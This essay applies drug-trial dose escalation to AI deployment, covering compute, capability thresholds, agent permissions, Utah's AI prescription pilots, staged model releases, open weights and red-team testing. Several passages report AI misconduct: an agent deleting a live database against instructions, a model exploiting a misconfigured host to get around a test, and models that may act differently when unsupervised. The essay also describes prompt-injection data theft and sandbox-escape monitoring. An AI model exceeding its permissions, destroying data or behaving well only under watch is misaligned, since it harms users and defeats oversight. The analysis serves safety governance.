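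Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate AI capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converts index scores into time horizons at 80% success and compares them with data on tasks inside AI companies. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. This is strong evidence against using benchmarks to forecast the automation of research. It is less relevant to misuse, because an attacker can pick the tasks that suit a model. Hacking is often one of them, since an attack either works or fails and the model can check the result.

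Capability also does badly on the last of the five tests, whether the dose can be reduced. A model's capability doesn't wear off as a drug does, and it can rise after release as users build better tools around the model.

### Ambiguous thresholds

Thresholds defined by danger avoid the problem of scales because they directly specify the ability that matters. Anthropic relied on them for more than two years. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that these thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it.

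Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, since a person with good answers may still fail at the laboratory bench. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

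Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for action.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe a second difficulty. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This was one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. The two problems make each other worse, because an ambiguous result leaves more room for wishful interpretation than a clear one, and the company that would bear the cost decides what the result means.

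The wording of a threshold can also change as models approach it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's next threshold for automated research used to be a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Williams and Freund still view the rewrite fairly positively, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

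Even so, the case for thresholds is strong. Nobody can say what harm becomes possible at 10²⁵ operations or an index score of 170, but a threshold such as "gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon" specifies the danger, the people involved and, by implication, the remedy. Anthropic says its biological threshold led it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies have since adopted similar filters. A vague threshold can therefore still lead companies to build safeguards, but it is much less useful for judging how large a step up the next model is.

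### A reading taken at each dose

Capability works better as a measurement taken at each dose than as the dose itself. From the 1980s onwards, cancer researchers tried a similar approach called pharmacologically guided dose escalation. They took a target exposure from studies in mice and measured drug levels in patients' blood at each dose. They raised the dose quickly while those levels were far below the target, and more slowly as the levels approached it. The method never replaced simpler rules, partly because patients varied and laboratories struggled to return results in time.

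An AI developer could set the next increase in effective compute in the same way, allowing a fourfold rise while every dangerous capability is well below its threshold and perhaps a rise of only a third once any of them comes close. The discretion that Anthropic's 2025 policy gave its responsible official was an informal version of this. If each domain were measured separately, the one closest to its threshold would determine the size of the increase, so the two models that tie on the general index could be given different increases.

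Noisy readings need their own rule. A developer could act on the top of the confidence interval, which is equivalent to judging a drug trial by its most exposed volunteer. For Opus 4.6, that would mean using 66 hours instead of 12. This rule would often hold a developer back because of poor measurement, but that would at least give it a reason to pay for better tests. The tests would also have to finish before the next step. METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, which a developer could fit between models, but Anthropic's laboratory trial shows that the most informative tests may take longer than building the next model.

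## Permissions and autonomy as the dose for AI agents

A developer that can't finish testing a model before the next one arrives can still decide what the current model may do. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to do things like read files, run programs, send messages or buy things. Someone has to grant it access to do each of these, and that access could serve as the dose. It includes which data the agent can read, change or delete, which credentials (passwords and keys) it holds, and whether it can reach the internet. It also includes how much the agent can spend, how long it can run unattended, and whether a person approves each action.

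### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role the user keeps.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
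| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops for approval only when it gets stuck or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works without the user, who can read its logs and switch it off |

The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, since a developer can run a very capable model at level 1. It also proposes certificates in which an outside body would set an agent's maximum level, much like the dose ceiling in a trial protocol.

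This scale measures supervision but not access. A level 5 agent that can only read weather forecasts is less dangerous than a level 3 agent that can move a company's money. A full statement of the dose must therefore list the agent's permissions as well as its level.

Many users already raise this dose on their own, usually with no fixed wait between increases and no rule for lowering it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs (the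 top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

### Why permissions make a good dose

Permissions meet the five tests for a dose better than compute or capability does. An administrator sets them before the agent starts, and anyone who opens the settings sees the same values. They can be raised in very small steps. A spending limit can rise from $300 to $400, the same one-third increase used late in a cancer dose-escalation trial, and an agent can gain one folder or one extra hour at a time. Two users of the same model can have different permissions, so a company can compare several dose levels at once. An administrator can also withdraw a permission in seconds, whereas a finished model keeps its abilities.

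Risk rises with access too, in the limited sense that adding a permission never makes the worst possible outcome milder. The agent can still do everything it could do before. But this ranks two sets of permissions only if one contains the other, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that can send email has a higher dose than one that can edit a database.

### When permissions combine, leak or leave damage behind

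Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. The programmer Simon Willison described the best-known set in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to text that strangers can write, and a way to send data out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. An attacker can therefore post a public message asking for private files, and an agent with all three permissions may send them. Removing any one of these permissions prevents this kind of theft.

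A trial that tested each permission alone would miss the danger that comes from combining them. Ten permissions need only ten single tests, but they also form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The size of a step depends on which permissions the agent already has. Internet access is a much larger step for an agent that can read a company's private email than for one that reads only public documents.

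An agent may also be able to access more than anyone meant to grant. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 describes a hacking test in which the target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program on the host machine and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. If the permissions granted on paper are like the milligrams in a drug trial, the agent's actual access is like exposure. Testers have to measure that access by trying to break out of the test environment themselves.

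Telling an agent not to do something limits it much less than withholding the permission to do it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing. The agent still had write access, so its dose, measured by its permissions, was high despite his instruction. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which lowered the dose.

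Lemkin recovered his data, but many actions can't be undone. Revoking an agent's access doesn't recall an email or retrieve data that someone has copied, just as fialuridine went on damaging patients' livers after investigators stopped giving it. Anthropic's study estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would include about four. An organisation could keep human approval for those four at every level of autonomy without much delay, provided its software can identify them beforehand.

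### Acne treatment in Utah

Utah is running something close to a real dose escalation of an AI agent's permissions and autonomy. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Patients upload photographs and answer questions about their health, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne, or refer them to a doctor.

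For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. The list of treatments stays the same throughout, so the main increase is in the system's permission to act without a physician's approval.

Published accounts disagree on the details. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) says the second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says it covers roughly the next 500 patients, for 600 in all. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence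 Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. It also describes a first stage in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription.

In the first stage, a doctor can catch a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, and the error still counts against the system. Nolla can therefore collect 100 results before any patient depends on an unchecked decision. Drug trials lack this advantage, because a volunteer has to take a drug before anyone learns what it does. If reviews in the second stage are daily, they partly serve the same purpose as sentinel dosing, because they limit how many patients a new fault can reach before a doctor sees it.

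To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time. It must also miss no "hard stops", the rules that block a prescription or hand the patient to a doctor. The state expects this record to cover hundreds of cases. If it applied the 95% rule to exactly 100 independent cases, the system could have up to five disagreements, and its chance of passing would be:

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
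|---|---|
| 97% | 92% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

This rule separates good systems from poor ones far better than the 3+3 rule separates safe doses from toxic ones, mainly because it uses 100 cases instead of three or six. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before launch. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass 79% of the time. Legion Health, which runs a separate Utah pilot for refilling psychiatric drugs, has a stricter target. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 requests and over 99% in the next 1,000.

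Whether a system meets a 95% agreement target can depend on how the state defines agreement. A third company, Doctronic, has an AI system that refills existing prescriptions for common conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the refills it recommended in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share that at least one of the two found appropriate rose to 97%.

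### No serious errors in 100 cases, or in 500

Many disagreements between a doctor and the system are trivial, so suppose reviewers count only serious errors and find none. By the 3/n rule, 100 clean cases give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%, and 500 clean cases lower that limit to about 0.6%. If the system then treated 10,000 people, a 3% rate would mean 300 serious errors and a 0.6% rate would mean 60. Either number may be tolerable for acne creams, whose side effects usually fade when the patient stops using them, but both would be far too high for a drug that can stop the heart.

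Even these figures assume that later patients resemble earlier ones. The same software handles every patient, so a fault that affects one kind of patient can affect everyone of that kind. Suppose 5% of patients have a skin tone that the system reads badly in photographs. Only about 25 of the first 500 patients would belong to that group, and seeing no errors among them would rule out only error rates above 11%.

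Ordinary patients also don't try to trick the system. After about three months of the refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they attacked the system. The state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The lack of serious incidents with patients supports that judgement, but it is almost no evidence of how well the system would withstand attackers.

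### What sends the system back a level

A single severe adverse event immediately returns a Utah pilot to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. Data breaches and critical system failures also return the pilot to full review. This is close to the stopping rule for trials in healthy volunteers, and it suits acne patients, who would gain little by accepting a serious risk.

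A gradual decline is harder to catch. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and made five serious errors, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Weekly check-ins with patients should reveal some of them. The state could also send the system back whenever agreement in a monthly sample fell below a fixed line. That line should be lower than the one for advancing. With samples of 100 and a line at 95%, a good system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 64% chance of being sent back at least once in a year. A line at 90% would almost never send that system back, and it would still have about a 90% chance each month of catching a system that had slipped to 85%.

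Doctronic needs Utah's approval to leave its first phase, and the state can end any pilot at any time. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the refill pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That reason is sensible at the lowest dose, where stopping adds little safety, but it no longer holds once the system starts to act alone.

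### Raising the dose within one agent

In the standard 3+3 trial, each patient stays at one dose and new patients receive the next. Some cancer trials raise the dose within a patient. *Accelerated titration designs for phase I clinical trials in oncology* (Simon and colleagues, 1997) allowed this when the patient had at most mild side effects in the previous cycle. Fewer patients then spend the whole trial on doses too low to help them. But a reaction at the third dose may come from that dose or from the accumulated effect of all three.

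Widening an agent's access as its record grows follows the same logic, as long as the agent doesn't change. Physicians judged that Doctronic's system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to refill, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning may improve the service, but in trial terms the tuned system is partly a new patient, because the earlier cases tested different behaviour. An operator that installs a stronger model while widening its access raises two doses at once. After a substantial change, the agent should drop back at least one level of access until it has a new record.

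Critics can object that good conduct at low access is weak evidence of good conduct at high access. An agent that could only read files had no way to delete the wrong one, so its clean record is no evidence of how it would behave with permission to delete. A model may also detect how closely people supervise it and behave differently once they stop. Drug trials don't have this second problem, because a patient's body doesn't change its response to a low dose in order to receive a higher one.

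The objection is stronger when an agent gains new kinds of action than when it keeps doing the same thing under lighter supervision. In Nolla's first stage, the system already makes the decisions it will later make alone, so 100 approved prescriptions are direct evidence about the next stage. They would be much weaker evidence for treating patients from the age of 13, which Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to do eventually. Operators of other agents can use the same method by having a person approve each deletion or payment an agent proposes until the record is long enough. This takes a lot of staff time, and it can't expose a model that behaves well only while it needs approval.

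Utah has since tightened the refill pilot along these lines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to approve refills in advance only for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, so a clean record with one kind of drug no longer lets the system refill another kind on its own. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the whole list needs 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250.

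## Breadth of release as the dose

The Utah pilots treat more patients as they loosen physician review. But a developer can widen access alone, keeping a finished model and its permissions fixed while admitting more people or different kinds of people. Staged release opens a model to larger groups, or with fewer restrictions, at each stage. It looks more like a clinical trial than anything else AI developers do.

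### More patients or a stronger dose

In a trial's terms, a wider release can mean more patients or a higher dose. If each user's risk is separate from everyone else's, new users are extra patients at the same dose. A pill doesn't become more dangerous to one volunteer because a thousand other people take it. More users add to the total harm, but they also help the developer estimate how often it occurs.

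The other possibility is to treat society as the patient and the number of users as the dose. Antibiotics work this way. A course may be safe for the person who takes it, but resistant bacteria spread as total use grows, and they harm people who never took the drug. Watching phase 1 trial volunteers more closely would not reveal that harm.

Three invented harms show why it matters which description fits. The first is a fault that affects one user in a million, independently of other users. The second is a crowding harm, which arises between users, as when a navigation app sends everyone down the same side street. Each pair of users has a one in a trillion chance of causing it. The third is an attack by a malicious user, which one person in 100,000 would attempt.

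| Users | Expected cases of the rare fault | Expected cases of the crowding harm | Chance that at least one attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 50 | almost 100% |

The expected number of cases of a rare fault grows in proportion to the number of users, so breadth of release acts as cohort size. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three million users without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, so a small first group cannot establish a rate that low.

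The crowding harm grows with the square of the number of users. At 100,000 users it causes a twentieth as many cases as the rare fault, but at 10 million it causes five times as many. A developer that ranked the two dangers by its early results would therefore underestimate crowding. Some crowding harms appear only when millions of people use the same system. Vaccines also affect people who don't take them, so researchers sometimes vaccinate whole villages at once. An AI developer could likewise learn more about crowding from 10,000 users in one town than from 10,000 scattered across the world.

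With an attacker, most of the danger arrives early, because one capable attacker with access can harm any number of people who never used the system. The kind of user therefore matters as much as the number of users. If vetting reduced the share of attackers from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, then 100,000 vetted users would carry the same 1% risk of including an attacker as 1,000 members of the public.

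Breadth does well on the five tests for a dose as long as the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer decides who gets an account, and can add users in small steps and revoke their access. Measurement is less exact, because one partner organisation may have five users or fifty thousand. Risk also rises with breadth, though the pattern differs from harm to harm.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

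The term "staged release" comes from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it published the smallest of four versions first and the largest nine months later. The four versions had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each increase was proportionally smaller than the one before, as in modified Fibonacci dosing.

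Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI raised capability and kept the potential audience constant, whereas the releases of 2026 mostly keep capability constant and widen the audience. OpenAI used the intervals between versions to study misuse and work with outside researchers, and in November 2019 it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, which limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting longer.

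### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the companies that got access first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got early access.

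Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model. Drug trials don't stage access for this reason, and the closest medical parallel is medicine given before chemotherapy to help patients tolerate it. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, the number of flaws patched would be a better guide than the number found to when society could tolerate a broader release.

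The second stage began on 2 June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and every organisation had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic wrote that day that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need.

One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, explaining that its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but when separate AI systems called classifiers detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had therefore increased the breadth of release while limiting what each new user could do. Existing partners could move to Mythos 5 with its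 cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Anthropic soon described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if each of the roughly 200 partner organisations had 1,000 people using Mythos Preview, the audience still grew about a thousandfold in one step.

### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. On 26 June it opened the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

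According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Many safety trials neglect the second question, but it also affects safety, because customers who run into constant false alarms will press a developer to weaken its filters. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT plans.

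Google used the same approach twice in the autumn. On 30 September it gave selected cyber defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cybersecurity guardrails, as Zorz reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). They received it through the Fairwind Program, which Flynn had introduced four weeks earlier in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust the guardrails for everyone else. During this stage Argon found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

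Google opened Argon to developers, companies and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) summarises the safety results Google published with the release. Outside testers got the model to help with less than 1% of the biology sub-tasks they tried, and attackers who hid instructions in text succeeded 0.7% of the time.

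The more capable Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* describes a release to some cyber defenders, then gradually to other trusted partners, with no date for the public. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced that the public got it on 10 November. Argon and Carbon each spent 13 days in restricted release. Two cases prove little, but a fixed timetable would produce equal waits, whereas waits that depended on results would usually differ.

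### What the phases of a drug trial would add

According to the FDA, phase 1 usually enrols 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000. By phase 4, millions may be taking the drug. Dose escalation happens mostly in phase 1, and the later phases test already chosen doses in more people, so a staged release of an unchanged model resembles phases 2 to 4 more than dose escalation.

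Even so, the match is loose. Phase 3 compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, and none of the 2026 releases had such a comparison group. Their first users were also mostly security specialists, who may behave differently from the public. Monitoring after release matches phase 4 more closely. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to look for new attacks.

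Drug approval also widens exposure, from a few thousand people to perhaps millions. If a harm never appears in a phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients, the trial rules out only rates above about one in a thousand. Regulators accept the jump because most drug harms, like the rare fault in the table, grow in proportion to the number of patients. An AI developer can't rely on that, because crowding harms grow faster than the number of users and a single attacker can do vastly disproportionate damage.

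### What result would have stopped the next stage?

The announcements of these AI releases contain plans and hopes for wider access, but nothing like a trial's stopping rules.

| Model | First users | Time until public release | Stated condition for going wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 63 days, in the form of Fable 5 | Safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse |
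| GPT-5.6 | A small group of approved partners | About two weeks expected | Reportedly, that everything went well |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted cyber defenders | 13 days | Stronger safeguards, with no stated standard |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Some cyber defenders, then other partners | 13 days | None beyond "as soon as possible" |

Anthropic came closest. In April, two months before it widened access, it set a condition that rightly concerned whether its safeguards were strong enough. But it attached no number to "strong enough" and judged for itself whether the condition was met. Outsiders can't tell what changed between 2 June, when adequate safeguards did not yet exist, and 9 June, when they did.

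Anthropic had evidence it could have used to build a rule. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If Anthropic had promised in April to wait should any official tester make such progress, the institute's result would have delayed the release, whereas a promise that required only 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would have allowed it to go ahead.

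The 1,000 hours also give limited assurance, because under the 3/n rule they exclude only success rates above about three per 1,000 hours. If members of the public spent 10,000 hours a day trying, up to 30 successes a day would still fit the evidence. Most of them would be less skilled than bounty hunters, but others could repeat a single success if the finder published the method.

### Do small advances need stages?

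Sceptics doubt that most releases need staging. If a new model is only slightly better than one already open to everyone, society has taken nearly the whole dose, and a restricted first stage protects it only from the small amount left. They argue that a developer would gain little from adding stages if it tests its models well, leaves a safety margin, makes the models resistant to jailbreaks and monitors their use. Anthropic made a similar argument when it defended Fable 5 in June, pointing out that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws that a reported jailbreak had exposed.

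The argument is sound for routine updates to hosted models, but it depends on developers knowing beforehand which advances are small. OpenAI concedes that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, attack or real use. An advance can also look modest overall but be large in one area. Carbon arrived two weeks after Argon's public release and, by Google's internal measure, wrote secure code successfully twice as often.

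Small advances add up as well. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 10% make a model 2.6 times as capable by whatever measure the developer uses. If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, none will seem to need a restricted stage. The developer could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a restricted stage.

The security concern behind restricting Mythos had a solid basis. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, took the restriction seriously because the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He has no stake in Anthropic's marketing, and the partners' later results support him. Some people suspect that companies restrict access to make their products sound more powerful. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit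 discussion in which commenters asked whether the talk around Mythos was hype and recalled GPT-2. Companies also ration new models because they lack the chips to serve everyone, which Anthropic gave as its reason for bringing Fable 5 to subscribers in stages.

### Who gets in first

Restricted access also gives power to whoever draws up the list. Many of Anthropic's launch partners were among the richest companies in the world, and they could protect their products months before smaller rivals. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but after the June expansion about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. When a government approves customers one by one, it can favour its friends or shut out foreigners. OpenAI complied with the request but objected that this process keeps the best tools from users,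 developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the norm.

Immediate release to everyone would not have been neutral either, because attackers would have received the model on the same day as the hospitals and water companies they might target. A two-week delay does little harm to most customers. The complaint is stronger against lasting restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 opened to the public, but that the version without cybersecurity safeguards stayed with selected partners and an Anthropic executive gave no clear timeline for wider access. A dose escalation has no counterpart to a permanent privileged tier of users, because each stage is meant to end.

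Drug trials limit this kind of favouritism by publishing their criteria for who may take part. AI developers could do the same and set a date on which each restriction expires unless someone gives a reason to extend it. Governments could let applicants appeal. Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

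### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are its parameters stored in ordinary computer files, no one can control access to the model any longer. Anyone can copy the files, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an account, a spending limit or a monitor. Users can also train the model further, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and pass on the altered copy. Publication therefore increases the breadth of release and removes most other restrictions at once.

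Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, because the developer has no way to find and delete every copy. A hosted model can be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company responded by switching off both models for everyone. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have shut down its own servers but not the copies held by others.

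Suppose a flaw leads to ten serious incidents a week and the developer notices after two weeks. If the developer hosts the model, it can switch the model off after about 20 incidents. If it has published the weights, the same rate produces 520 incidents in the first year, and more will follow until people stop using the model or find another defence. The developer may issue a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it.

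This also explains why OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size. When a developer publishes weights, that version is available to everyone from the first day. The developer can't start with 50 trusted organisations and then add 150 more, so it can only start with a weaker model.

Supporters of open weights have a good answer to the complaint about power. Published weights let researchers inspect a model and let a small hospital run it privately, without permission from a company or a government. Nobody can then withdraw a useful tool for political reasons. For a model with modest dangerous abilities, these benefits can easily outweigh the loss of control. Publishing the weights is harder to defend when a model gives attackers a large advantage, because the developer must judge the danger correctly beforehand.

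A developer could still make publication the last stage, after hosting the model for several months. Ordinary hosted use would reveal common faults, but little about how the model behaves without its safeguards. To learn that, testers would have to remove the safeguards and try to misuse the model before the developer published the files.

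## Who is exposed first: staff, red teams and trusted testers

Testers who attack a model before its release are a little like phase 1 volunteers. Both groups are small and meet the product early, so that faults show up before everyone else has it. But in the Northwick Park drug trial, the same six men agreed to take the drug, were monitored by doctors for symptoms, and fell ill. In AI development, these roles are split among different parties.

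| Party | Does the developer watch it for signs of trouble? | Did it agree to take part? | Does it suffer if something goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in a drug trial | Yes, closely | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| Model under test | Yes, through logs and monitors | The question rarely comes up | Not from the harms the tests look for |
| Employee using the model | Partly | Yes, as part of the job | Sometimes |
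| Hired tester | Partly | Yes, by contract | Rarely |
| Customer | Partly | Yes, by accepting terms of use | Sometimes |
| Bystander | No | No | Often |

Developers run these tests to find out whether a model will hurt people, so those people, rather than the model being observed, correspond to the patients in a dose-escalation trial. Many of them never use the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that had no part in the tests.

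This makes harm harder to notice. A doctor can ask a volunteer how he feels, but a developer can read everything its model did and still not know what happened to the person affected. It also changes what counts as a small cohort. Ten employees running an agent in a sealed test environment expose almost nobody, but the same ten running it on the open internet potentially expose anyone with a connected computer. An AI cohort should therefore include everyone the model could reach and harm at that stage, as well as the people with accounts.

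### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI exposes people to a new model in a fixed order. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

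During research, OpenAI trains the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. It tests these environments by having teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors track everything the most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Another system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. As long as the barriers hold, nobody outside the company is exposed, so this stage resembles the laboratory and animal work that comes before a drug trial.

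Before internal deployment, OpenAI checks whether the model does what it should and whether the monitors notice when it does something dangerous. After that, staff can let the model go online and work inside the company's own systems, which makes them the closest equivalent to a trial's first cohort.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Similarly, drug developers run human trials after animal studies because the animal studies can miss problems.

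Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. Some outside testers work as red teams. *Responsible capability scaling*, part of a UK government paper, defines these as people who observe a system from an adversary's perspective to learn how someone could compromise or misuse it. The paper recommends red teaming at several points, including during training and after release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. Selected customers, such as the first organisations to get Mythos Preview, are usually the last group to get access before the public.

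Red teams and institutes produce a different kind of result than a clinical trial does. A tester who gets a model to write a working attack is not harmed, but the result shows what somebody else could do to a third person. That makes it closer to a worrying blood test than to a toxic reaction.

### Evaluators inside the company

Independent testers have usually worked from outside the company. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside it, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include such evaluators.

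Embedded evaluators get access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence was internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools.

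Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test their safeguards, and assess whether they behave as their developers intend. These evaluators are observers, not members of the cohort, and would correspond to the drug trial monitors who visit a hospital and compare patients' records with the investigators' reports.

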